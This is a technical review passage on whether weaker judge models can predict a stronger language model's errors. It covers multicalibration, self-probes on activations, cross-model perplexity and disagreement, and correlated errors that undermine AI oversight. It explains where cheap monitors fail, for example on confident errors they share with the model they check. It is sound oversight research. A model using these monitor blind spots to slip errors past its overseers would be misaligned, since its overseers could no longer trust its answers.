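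Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the condition to language models. They contrast questions about the capitals of US states with requests for academic citations. Suppose a judge gives 80% confidence to 50 answers of each kind, and 48 of the capitals and 32 of the citations are right. The judge is calibrated overall, because 80 of the 100 answers are right, but its confidence is 16 points too low on capitals and 16 points too high on citations.

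The standard algorithm uses the labels to find the group and confidence level with the worst miscalibration, weighted by the number of answers affected. It changes those scores to the observed share of right answers, then repeats until no large miscalibration remains. In the example, it would raise the scores for capitals to 96% and lower those for citations to 64%. This would also improve the ranking, raising the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.75. But the two wrong capitals would still get the same score as the 48 right ones.

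Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every possible group, because one possible group is the wrong answers. Once the outcomes are known, someone can always find a set of cases that did worse than predicted, which may be due to a flaw in the predictor or to chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only within groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the available data. They also proved that achieving multicalibration is as hard as a known learning problem, which is roughly to find a rule that does a little better than guessing whenever a clearly better rule exists.

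A weaker judge can learn from labels that the stronger model gets 36% of citations wrong, and lower its confidence in citations accordingly. But labels don't enable it to distinguish a sound proof from one with a subtle gap. If the two look the same to the judge, it gives them the same confidence, and more labels only make that confidence a more precise estimate of how often such proofs are sound.

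A judge's confidence can match accuracy on average while hiding large differences between groups of answers that it doesn't distinguish. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines answers from Qwen3-8B using a predictor already calibrated by topic. For computer-security answers to which the predictor gave 70% to 80% confidence, the average confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. But when the chain of thought had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. A judge that sees only the question can't separate these two groups. On four benchmarks, calibrating by groups based on the reasoning as well as by topic reduced the average squared error of the confidences by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with calibrating by topic alone.

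Someone usually has to think of a group of questions before testing a model's calibration on it. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that searches for groups automatically. The method learns to place questions close together when the model's confidence is wrong in the same direction on them, then averages the error over neighbouring questions. In tests of twelve language models on four benchmarks, it often found groups of questions on which a model was overconfident or underconfident that were not visible in the model's overall calibration. For some pairs of model and benchmark, though, miscalibration varied little between questions. In tests on artificial data, the method performed worst when the miscalibration was slight and changed direction over short distances.

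Finer groups also need more labels. If 80% of a group's answers are right, 100 labelled answers give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Dividing those 100 answers among 20 groups leaves five for each and raises the standard error to 18 points. Detommaso and colleagues note that multicalibration methods tend to overfit because the sets they correct may contain very few examples.

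### Labels for tasks that no one can grade

All of these methods, including the automatic search for groups, need graded answers from the stronger model. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only on tasks that can be graded automatically, and Detommaso and colleagues assume that a labelled dataset exists. This requirement excludes the tasks where a weaker judge would be most valuable, such as checking a research argument that is too difficult for any available person or model to grade.

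Another model could do the grading. Hayes and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade five of their 20 benchmarks against written rubrics. Ashley and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B for all of their labels and showed it the reference answers where the datasets had them. A task that no one can solve would have no reference answers, and even having them may not be enough. The scientific programming dataset was the only one where report cards and fine-tuning often failed to help, and Ashley and colleagues suspect that their judge wasn't capable enough to grade the code.

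If the grader consistently misses one kind of error, the predictor will learn to miss it too. Suppose the stronger model gets 80 of 100 proofs right, and the grader accepts 10 of the 20 wrong ones because it misses the gap in them. The labels show an accuracy of 90%, so a predictor calibrated to them will be overconfident by 10 percentage points. Testing the predictor on new proofs won't reveal the problem if the same grader marks them. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies multicalibration with weaker labels, but its test data include tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where people can provide better labels to check the result.

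Developers could also train a predictor on tasks they can grade and use it on tasks they can't, but the poor transfer between datasets is a reason not to rely on this. Without labels from the new task, they couldn't rescale the predictor's confidences or check whether it still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

Some answers can be graded later, when a forecast comes true or fails, a program breaks in use, or a chemist runs the proposed reaction. These labels don't depend on a grader's ability, but they arrive slowly, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The calibrator's results on unseen models suggest that old records would still help to rank a new model's answers, but that the calibrator's confidence estimates would be less reliable. On four open models it had not seen in training, those estimates were off by 26 points on average until Hayes and colleagues rescaled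 them with 100 new labels for each model.

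## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider can

Training an outside judge on more labels improves its predictions, but it can't supply information the judge never sees. As a model processes a question, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, and some of these may carry information about its upcoming answer that no outsider could work out. Researchers call this privileged or private self-knowledge. If a model has a lot of it, even a perfectly trained outside judge will miss errors that the model could have flagged.

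The usual test gives the same evidence about a model's behaviour to two predictors, one built on the model itself and one built on another model. If the first predicts better, the model counts as having private knowledge of itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard from Song and colleagues, under which the model must beat every outside method that needs no more compute. Experiments on answer correctness have compared models with only a few outside methods, so a better one might still match any model that came out ahead.

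### Models predicting each other's correctness

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, argue that models have little or no private knowledge of their own correctness. They fine-tuned two models of nearly equal size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether an answer to an MMLU question was right. Each model learned to predict its own correctness and, in a separate run, the other's, from about 10,000 graded answers. In one version the predictor saw the question and the full answer, and in the other it saw only the question. The AUROCs on about 3,500 new questions were:

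| Predictor | Llama's correctness, answer shown | Llama's correctness, question only | Qwen's correctness, answer shown | Qwen's correctness, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.788 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.875 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.763 |

When the answer was shown, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness much better than Llama did. But Qwen was the stronger model, with 83.5% of the MMLU questions right against Llama's 78.3%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute its better predictions to this. A judge that can answer a question correctly can compare its own answer with the one it is shown. The result is good evidence that a stronger outsider can predict a model's errors better than the model itself can, but little evidence about whether a weaker one can.

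Hiding the answer removes most of this advantage. The two models then predicted Llama's correctness about equally well, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither has special knowledge of itself. They rely mainly on accuracy, though, and all four question-only predictors were within a point of the accuracy they would have got by always predicting that the answer was right. AUROC is more informative, and by that measure Qwen led Llama by 0.031 in predicting Qwen's correctness but by only 0.006 in predicting Llama's. If Qwen were just a better predictor, the two leads should be similar, so Qwen may know a little about its own correctness that Llama doesn't, though a difference this small could be noise.

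The judge's ability also mattered more than self-knowledge when the models weren't fine-tuned. Xiao and colleagues had five smaller models predict their own correctness and one another's. Qwen3-8B was the best judge, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84 across all five models, while the other four scored 0.59 to 0.72 when judging their own answers. Qwen3-8B's lowest score was on its own answers, possibly because a judge tends to repeat the mistakes it made when answering.

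The Generalized Correctness Model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the graded answers of eight models, provides the most encouraging result for small judges. It predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.788 for Llama3-70B fine-tuned on its own graded answers. Qwen3-8B is newer than Llama3-70B, so the two may be much closer in capability than their sizes suggest.

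Research on other kinds of behaviour is divided. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model trained on a second model's record predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did after the same training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, given their own measured history. Their predictions correlated with the actual frequencies at 0.19, while an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same history. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, a model's explanation of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than an outside model's explanation did, even when the outside model was stronger. Part of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own reasoning text, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text.

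### Probes on a model's own activations

A probe can test for private knowledge without asking the model to judge itself. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether six open models would answer trivia questions correctly, using each model's activations after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. To represent an outsider, they trained classifiers on embeddings of the same questions from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers did slightly better than the probes on new trivia questions. On other factual datasets the probes did better, by 0.05 to 0.18 AUROC for naming the country a city is in and by 0.10 to 0.22 for the birth years of notable people. Neither method worked on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

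This suggests that an outsider is at the greatest disadvantage on unfamiliar kinds of factual question, where the trained weak predictors also did poorly. But the outsider here was an embedding model, which doesn't answer questions, and another language model's activations might have transferred as well as the model's own. A probe on a model's own activations can also succeed without detecting any self-knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that such a probe may learn only which topics the model is bad at, and so predict failure even on questions in those topics that the model can answer.

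In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its errors better than other models' activations do. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, they trained a "self-probe" on Llama's activations at the end of the question, and outside probes on the activations of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model reading the same question. They trained all the probes on the same labels, which marked Llama's answers as right or wrong. They then repeated this for Qwen and Gemma.

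On the full test sets, the self-probes had almost no advantage over the outside probes. The two matched in mathematics, and on factual questions only Gemma's self-probe was clearly ahead, by about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness, so they may just represent questions better.

### The disagreement subset

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that using the full test sets obscured models' private knowledge. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math questions, so an outside probe on Qwen could predict Llama's success fairly well just by predicting Qwen's. To rule this out, they looked only at the disagreement subset, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

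An invented example with ten questions shows what this changes. Both probes try to predict whether the answering model is right:

| Question | Answering model | Outside model | Outside probe's score | Self-probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | right | right | 0.90 each | 0.90 each |
| 4, 5 and 6 | wrong | wrong | 0.10 each | 0.10 each |
| 7 | right | wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 8 | right | wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |
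| 9 | wrong | right | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 10 | wrong | right | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The answering model gets five questions right and five wrong, which makes 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Both probes correctly rank the 21 pairs that include at least one of the first six questions, on which the models agree. The other four pairs match question 7 or 8 with question 9 or 10. The outside probe ranks one of them correctly and the self-probe ranks three. Over all ten questions, the AUROCs look similar, at 0.88 for the outside probe and 0.96 for the self-probe, but on the disagreement subset they are 0.25 and 0.75.

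The subset where only one of the two models is right is the right place to look for private knowledge, because the outside model's success no longer tracks the other model's success there. A probe that perfectly predicted the outside model's success would rank every pair in the subset the wrong way round, yet it would look excellent on the full set. Real models agree even more often than the two in the example, which makes this failure harder still to see on the full set. If two models agree on 80% of questions and each answers half of all the questions correctly, only 4% of the pairs lie within the subset.

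The self-probe's scores fall here too, because the subset excludes questions that both models find easy or both find hard. A general sense of difficulty is enough to rank those questions correctly. Most of the remaining questions are borderline, and a model's success on them is harder to predict by any method.

The researchers still trained the probes on all of the questions and restricted only the testing to the subset. If they had restricted training too, an outside probe could have learned to predict its own model's success and reverse the prediction, because exactly one of the two models is correct on each question in the subset.

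On factual questions, the self-probes beat the best outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ashuach and colleagues report a lead of about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score, so a self-probe that scores 0.525 against an outside probe's 0.500 leads by 5%. When a fourth model, Qwen3-32B, was added to the outsiders, the three original models led by only 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. The reported figures imply that the self-probes scored roughly 0.50 to 0.58 on the subset and the best outside probes 0.48 to 0.56. Using each network's best layer instead of the average over layers increases the lead to between 0.03 and 0.08, but the self-probes still score below 0.6.

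So these models seem to have some private knowledge about facts, but far too little to filter answers with. The subset also exaggerates what an outside judge would lose in practice, because it makes up only a fifth of the factual questions and penalizes the outsider for using a signal that is useful on the rest. In a few combinations, the self-probe was barely above chance, and much of its lead came from the outside probe being slightly below chance.

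A much earlier experiment also found a small effect. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training data, and trained each to predict whether it could answer a trivia question correctly. Each model's average prediction was about six points higher on questions that only it got right than on questions that only the other got right. Model A averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B averaged 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right.

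### Facts and mathematics

In mathematics, the self-probes had no lead even on the disagreement subset. On GSM1K the outside probes were better at most layers, although that subset had only 142 to 216 questions per pair of models. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem comes from its structure, which any model can read from the question, whereas recalling an obscure birth year depends on what the model learned in training. On factual questions, the self-probe's lead was near zero in the early layers, became reliable a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and then grew, as it would if the private signal came from retrieving a memory.

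Much of what the probes detected was familiarity with the subject. When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the answering model kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets. On GSM1K, they fell to chance, since names and nouns reveal little about how hard a calculation is.

All of these probes read only the question, so they can't detect private information that arises while the model writes its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of such information. Once the baseline included question difficulty, activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much activations add to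 a detector that already uses information from the model's output. On multiple-choice questions, they added 0.029 AUROC for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task that asked whether identifiers exist in a database, they added at most 0.004, because the output-based detector was already close to perfect. An outside judge with good access to the output would therefore have lost little in these tests by not seeing the activations.

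### Confident errors that the model can't detect either

A model's private knowledge of its own errors puts an outsider at a disadvantage only if it covers the errors that matter. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found signs that it may not cover confident errors. They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, with accuracy defined as the probability the model gives to the correct option. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after training on question categories left out of the training data.

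To find out what the models had learned, Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities the model gives them. Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong.

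On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is probably because the arithmetic test questions, which were easy multiplications, closely resembled the training questions, which included harder multiplications and easy additions. The medical test questions came from different fields than the training questions, such as ophthalmology. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also went back to tracking consistency when the researchers tested them on medicine and general science.

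Consistency tracking appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while accuracy tracking appeared later and did not carry far beyond the training data. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the confidence that models state in words.

An outsider can obtain both of these signals by sampling the model repeatedly to estimate its consistency and using a graded record to learn how accurate it is on familiar topics. Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer learning from examples. Consistency may also explain part of the self-probes' small lead on factual questions, since the outside probes had no samples of the answering model's answers. Ashuach and colleagues did not test whether sampling would close the gap.

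A model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors "may not be detectable from the inside". In that case, an outside judge with different training data could have an advantage, because it may not share the false belief. But Yax and colleagues tested small models that answered without a chain of thought, and a model that reasons might find some of its confident errors by checking its work.

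### Judges much weaker than the answering model

Most of these comparisons used models of similar size, either 7 to 9 billion parameters or 70 to 72 billion. The results may not hold for a much weaker judge, because the outsider's success depended on the models failing on the same questions. If a strong model gets 95% of questions right and a weak one gets 60%, they can both be right or both be wrong on at most 65% of them, compared with 75% to 80% for the similar-sized models in the disagreement test.

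In one test, Ashuach and colleagues used a larger difference in size, with Qwen3-32B as the answering model and the three smaller models as outsiders. On the full factual datasets, the best small model's activations predicted Qwen3-32B's correctness slightly better than its own did, by 0.006 to 0.014 AUROC. On the disagreement subset, Qwen3-32B's own activations did better by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, and had no lead on Mintaka. Private knowledge was therefore no larger an obstacle here than between models of similar size, although a cheap monitor and a frontier system would differ far more in size.

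Judging a finished answer is harder for a small model. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on the graded answers of Gemma3-27B, and its verdicts on new answers were correct 79.4% of the time. Calling every answer right would have scored 78.8%. Gemma3-27B reached 82.5% on its own answers, but the outsider Qwen2.5-72B reached 84.9% on the same answers, so Gemma3-27B's advantage over the small judge need not come from private knowledge. The small judge probably lacked ability, and access to the larger model's activations might not have made up for that.

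## Disagreement between models as a sign of confident error

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, a judge that doesn't share its error may favour a different one. Looking for such disagreements is a good way to find confident errors when the judge is more accurate than the answering model, but when it is less accurate, most disagreements are probably due to the judge's own mistakes.

### How probable the answer looks to a second model

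In Gorbett and Jana's method, the judge reads the question and the finished answer in one pass. At each token of the answer, this pass yields the probability the judge would have given that token. Cross-model perplexity combines these probabilities into one score:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p_t)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the judge's probability for token t. Suppose the answering model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and "1942" is a single token. If the judge gives it a probability of 0.02, the perplexity is 1/0.02 = 50. If the judge gives it 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.02, the perplexity is about 8. A high perplexity means the judge would probably have generated a different answer.

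Cross-model entropy comes from the same pass and is the average entropy of the judge's probabilities over the answer's tokens:

CME = (1/T) × Σ H_t, where H_t = −Σ p_t(v) × log p_t(v)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the judge's vocabulary. Entropy is low when the judge assigns most of the probability to one token, whether or not that token is in the answer.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters, in up to 15 pairs per benchmark. They used TriviaQA both with and without a passage containing the answer. The average AUROCs were:

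| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model's own entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

The improvement on MMLU is large and comes from the errors that a model's own entropy misses. With OLMo-7B answering and Llama-3-8B judging, the average perplexity was 154 times higher when only OLMo was wrong than when both were right, while OLMo's own entropy hardly differed. The method helped much less on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, where the answer is a long solution and most of its tokens may be fine. On trivia without a passage, the answering model's own entropy was the best of the three measures.

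Asking the judge directly whether the answer was correct worked far worse. The probability it gave to "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53 on MMLU and both versions of TriviaQA. For GSM8K, the paper gives two conflicting figures, 0.60 over 15 pairs and 0.46 over eight of them. Prompting small models again failed to bring out information they had.

Having the judge answer the question itself, then checking whether the two answers matched, did even better on most benchmarks. This method reached 0.898 on GSM8K, though it required the judge to generate a full solution. However, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the judges, solved 90% of these problems, so comparing against its answers was almost the same as comparing against the correct ones.

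### When the judge is the weaker model

In every pair Gorbett and Jana tested, the judge was at least as accurate as the answering model. Their results therefore can't establish that a weaker judge would work, and they acknowledge that they tested no such pairs. On MMLU, they found no correlation between the capability gap and the AUROC of cross-model perplexity, and they suggest that differences in training matter more on this benchmark than having a stronger judge. But this finding doesn't cover judges weaker than the answering model.

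The judge's perplexity was a poor guide to errors when the judge was only slightly more accurate than the model it judged. In the five cases where its lead was less than five points, AUROCs ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. The lowest came from Qwen2.5-7B judging Mistral-7B on trivia with a passage, where Qwen led by one point. Qwen gave Mistral's right answers a higher perplexity than its wrong ones more often than not. Mistral's own entropy reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers.

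The small gap may not fully explain that failure. Mistral's own perplexity did even worse, at 0.30, so the wording of its answers may also have contributed. Perplexity penalizes a correct answer that the judge would have phrased differently. Cross-model entropy, which is less sensitive to phrasing, still reached 0.77 for this pair.

A more basic problem is that disagreement more often comes from the weaker judge's errors than from the answering model's. For example, an answering model might get 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a judge 60. If their errors are independent, the judge is wrong on 40% of the 10 questions the answering model gets wrong, or 4 questions. In the second column below, the models share more errors, and the judge is wrong on 8 of the 10.

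| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54 | 58 |
| Only the judge wrong | 36 | 32 |
| Only the answering model wrong | 6 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Disagreements | 42 | 34 |
| Disagreements in which the answering model is wrong | 14% | 6% |
| Agreements in which the answering model is wrong | 7% | 12% |

With independent errors, checking the answers on which the models disagree is only slightly better than checking answers at random, which would find an error 10% of the time. With shared errors it is worse than random, because the answers on which the models agree are more likely to be wrong. If the 90% model judged the 60% model instead, the same disagreements would be excellent flags, since the answering model would be wrong in 86% of them with independent errors and 94% with shared ones.

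How much sharing does it take to make disagreement useless? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that relates the share of questions both models get wrong to their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example, the answering model has an error rate of 0.1 and the other model has an error rate of 0.4. The first column assumes no correlation between their errors, and the second assumes a correlation of about 0.27. At a correlation of about 0.15, the answering model is wrong in 10% of the disagreements, which is the same as its overall error rate, so disagreement doesn't help predict whether it is wrong.

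These counts treat disagreement as all or nothing, and a graded signal might work better. Suppose a judge gives the answer's only token a probability of 0.02. It may have put the other 0.98 on a single alternative, or it may have spread its probability evenly over 50 tokens. The perplexity is 50 in both cases, but the entropy is 0.1 in the first and 3.9 in the second. High entropy suggests that the judge has no definite answer of its own, so an operator could ignore disagreements where the judge's entropy is high. Gorbett and Jana scored the two signals separately, so it is unclear how much this would help. It would not remove the cases in which the weaker judge is confidently wrong.

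### Several models of similar size

Another way to reduce the influence of one judge's ignorance is to use several. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the answers of five models from different developers, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They turned each answer into an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were:

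- own inconsistency = 1 − S_self
- disagreement = S_self − S_cross
- total uncertainty = own inconsistency + disagreement = 1 − S_cross

S_self is the average similarity among the answering model's own samples, and S_cross is the average similarity between those samples and the other models' answers. If a model gives the same date every time, S_self is 1 and its inconsistency is 0. If the other models give different dates and S_cross is 0.4, the disagreement is 0.6 and the total is also 0.6.

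The disagreement term was most useful for detecting confident errors. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones had clearly higher disagreement between models than the right ones. Adding disagreement to the model's own inconsistency raised the pooled AUROC from 0.707 to 0.746 over ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA.

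Taking more samples from one model worked less well than comparing answers from different models. On TriviaQA, 20 samples from Llama-3.1-8B gave an AUROC of 0.81, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.89.

Unlike Gorbett and Jana, Hamidieh and colleagues also tested an answering model stronger than the models it was compared with. They compared Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the total still had a higher AUROC than Qwen's own inconsistency. But both measures tended to get worse as the answering model grew.

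Other results in the same paper are less encouraging for weaker judges. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, and adding the others' disagreement lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. On the summarization task XSum, Qwen2.5-7B got 48% right and no other model got more than 20%. The disagreement term alone had an AUROC of 0.31 there, well below chance. Hamidieh and colleagues suspect that disagreement with less reliable models is the cause.

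That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Each dataset had only 100 prompts. The disagreement term also tends to be low when a model's own samples vary, because S_self is then low, and this can push the term's AUROC below chance even if the other models are good. Llama also ranked less accurately on NQ-open, a set of questions from real search queries, where it was third best of the five.

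Disagreement worked best on questions with one correct answer that every model would phrase in much the same way. Two good summaries of an article can differ a lot, and the method counts that difference as uncertainty.

### Errors that models share

All of these methods miss an error that the judge also makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, whose questions have four options, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

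Pairs of models agreed on more of their errors when they shared a developer or base architecture. They also agreed on more errors when both models were more accurate, even after the researchers controlled for developer and, in the Hugging Face data, for architecture and size.

Two models that are both wrong can still disagree if there are more than two options, so disagreement is more useful than it was in the yes-or-no count. Suppose the 100 questions have four options, and the models choose the same wrong option on 60% of the 8 questions they both get wrong. They then disagree on the other 3 or so, and the answering model is wrong in about 5 of 37 disagreements, or 14%. But the overlap can be much higher on specialized material. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At that rate, the answering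 model would be wrong in about 3 of 35 disagreements, or 9%, which is slightly worse than checking at random.

Kim and colleagues also graded models using other models' answers as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the errors they shared as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked them wrong when they were right and it was wrong. In the four-option example, the 60% judge would estimate the 90% model's accuracy at about 63%. A weak judge that relies on its own answers will therefore greatly overestimate a strong model's overconfidence.

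Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of shared mistakes that takes the models' accuracy into account. Two models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are. The measure, called CAPA, is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most there could be:

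CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The researchers average this over all questions. For the expected agreement, they imagine two independent models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

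Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. (If k varies, the formula uses the average of 1/(k − 1).) A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. In the four-option example with shared errors, if each model is certain of its choice, the observed agreement is about 0.63 and the expected agreement is 0.55, so CAPA is about 0.17.

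Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so they don't explain the trend. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models.

Sharing mistakes also affected how models graded one another. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

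### Whether a weaker judge is more independent

The trend Goel and colleagues found is among models of about equal ability. It makes frontier models less reliable as checks on one another, but a weaker judge might share fewer of a frontier model's errors.

In a 2026 study, frontier models tended to share errors with each other much more than with small open models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. On RewardBench, a benchmark for this task, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Between frontier models and small open models, the correlation was only 0.07. Part of that difference comes from their unequal error rates. The frontier models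 were wrong 11% of the time on average and the small models 34%, and at those rates the correlation can't exceed about 0.49.

However, a more independent judge is not necessarily a better one. The following estimates apply the formula for shared errors to the average error rates and correlations that Hossain and colleagues report. If a small open model checks a frontier model's choices, the two disagree on about 35 of 100 pairs, and the frontier model is wrong on about 6 of those 35. If the judge is instead a frontier model from another provider, whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the first model's, the two disagree on about 11 pairs, and the first model is again wrong on about 6. The weaker judge exposes roughly the same number of errors but requires three times as many checks. Checking its disagreements is still better than checking pairs at random, because the frontier model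 is wrong on about 18% of them, compared with 11% of all pairs.

Gorbett and colleagues also found that accuracy mattered more than independence among 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They used probes to read each model's verdicts from its activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. On average, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

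Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel of n judges is worth with

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their ten open judges, with a correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5, and the three frontier models on RewardBench only 1.4. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its worth from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different providers still did better on their own, at 93.3%.

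Pairwise correlations may also understate how often every model in a panel gets the same question wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics and code, they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. This was rare on multiple-choice questions, including multiple-choice versions of the science questions that all the models had failed in open-ended form. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a panel look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

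A high correlation between models' errors doesn't always mean that they share false beliefs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

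Measuring shared errors requires known answers, which the hardest tasks lack. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no labels. They give two models two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "A is larger than B" and "A is smaller than B" for two different numbers. If both models mark both claims as true, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

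The check can prove that shared errors exist, but not that they are rare. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so the check cannot distinguish them from correct answers. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, and the check could certify only 2% to 11%. It would find even fewer shared errors in models that have learned to answer such pairs of claims consistently, however many false beliefs they share.

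## How judges treat hedged and confident answers

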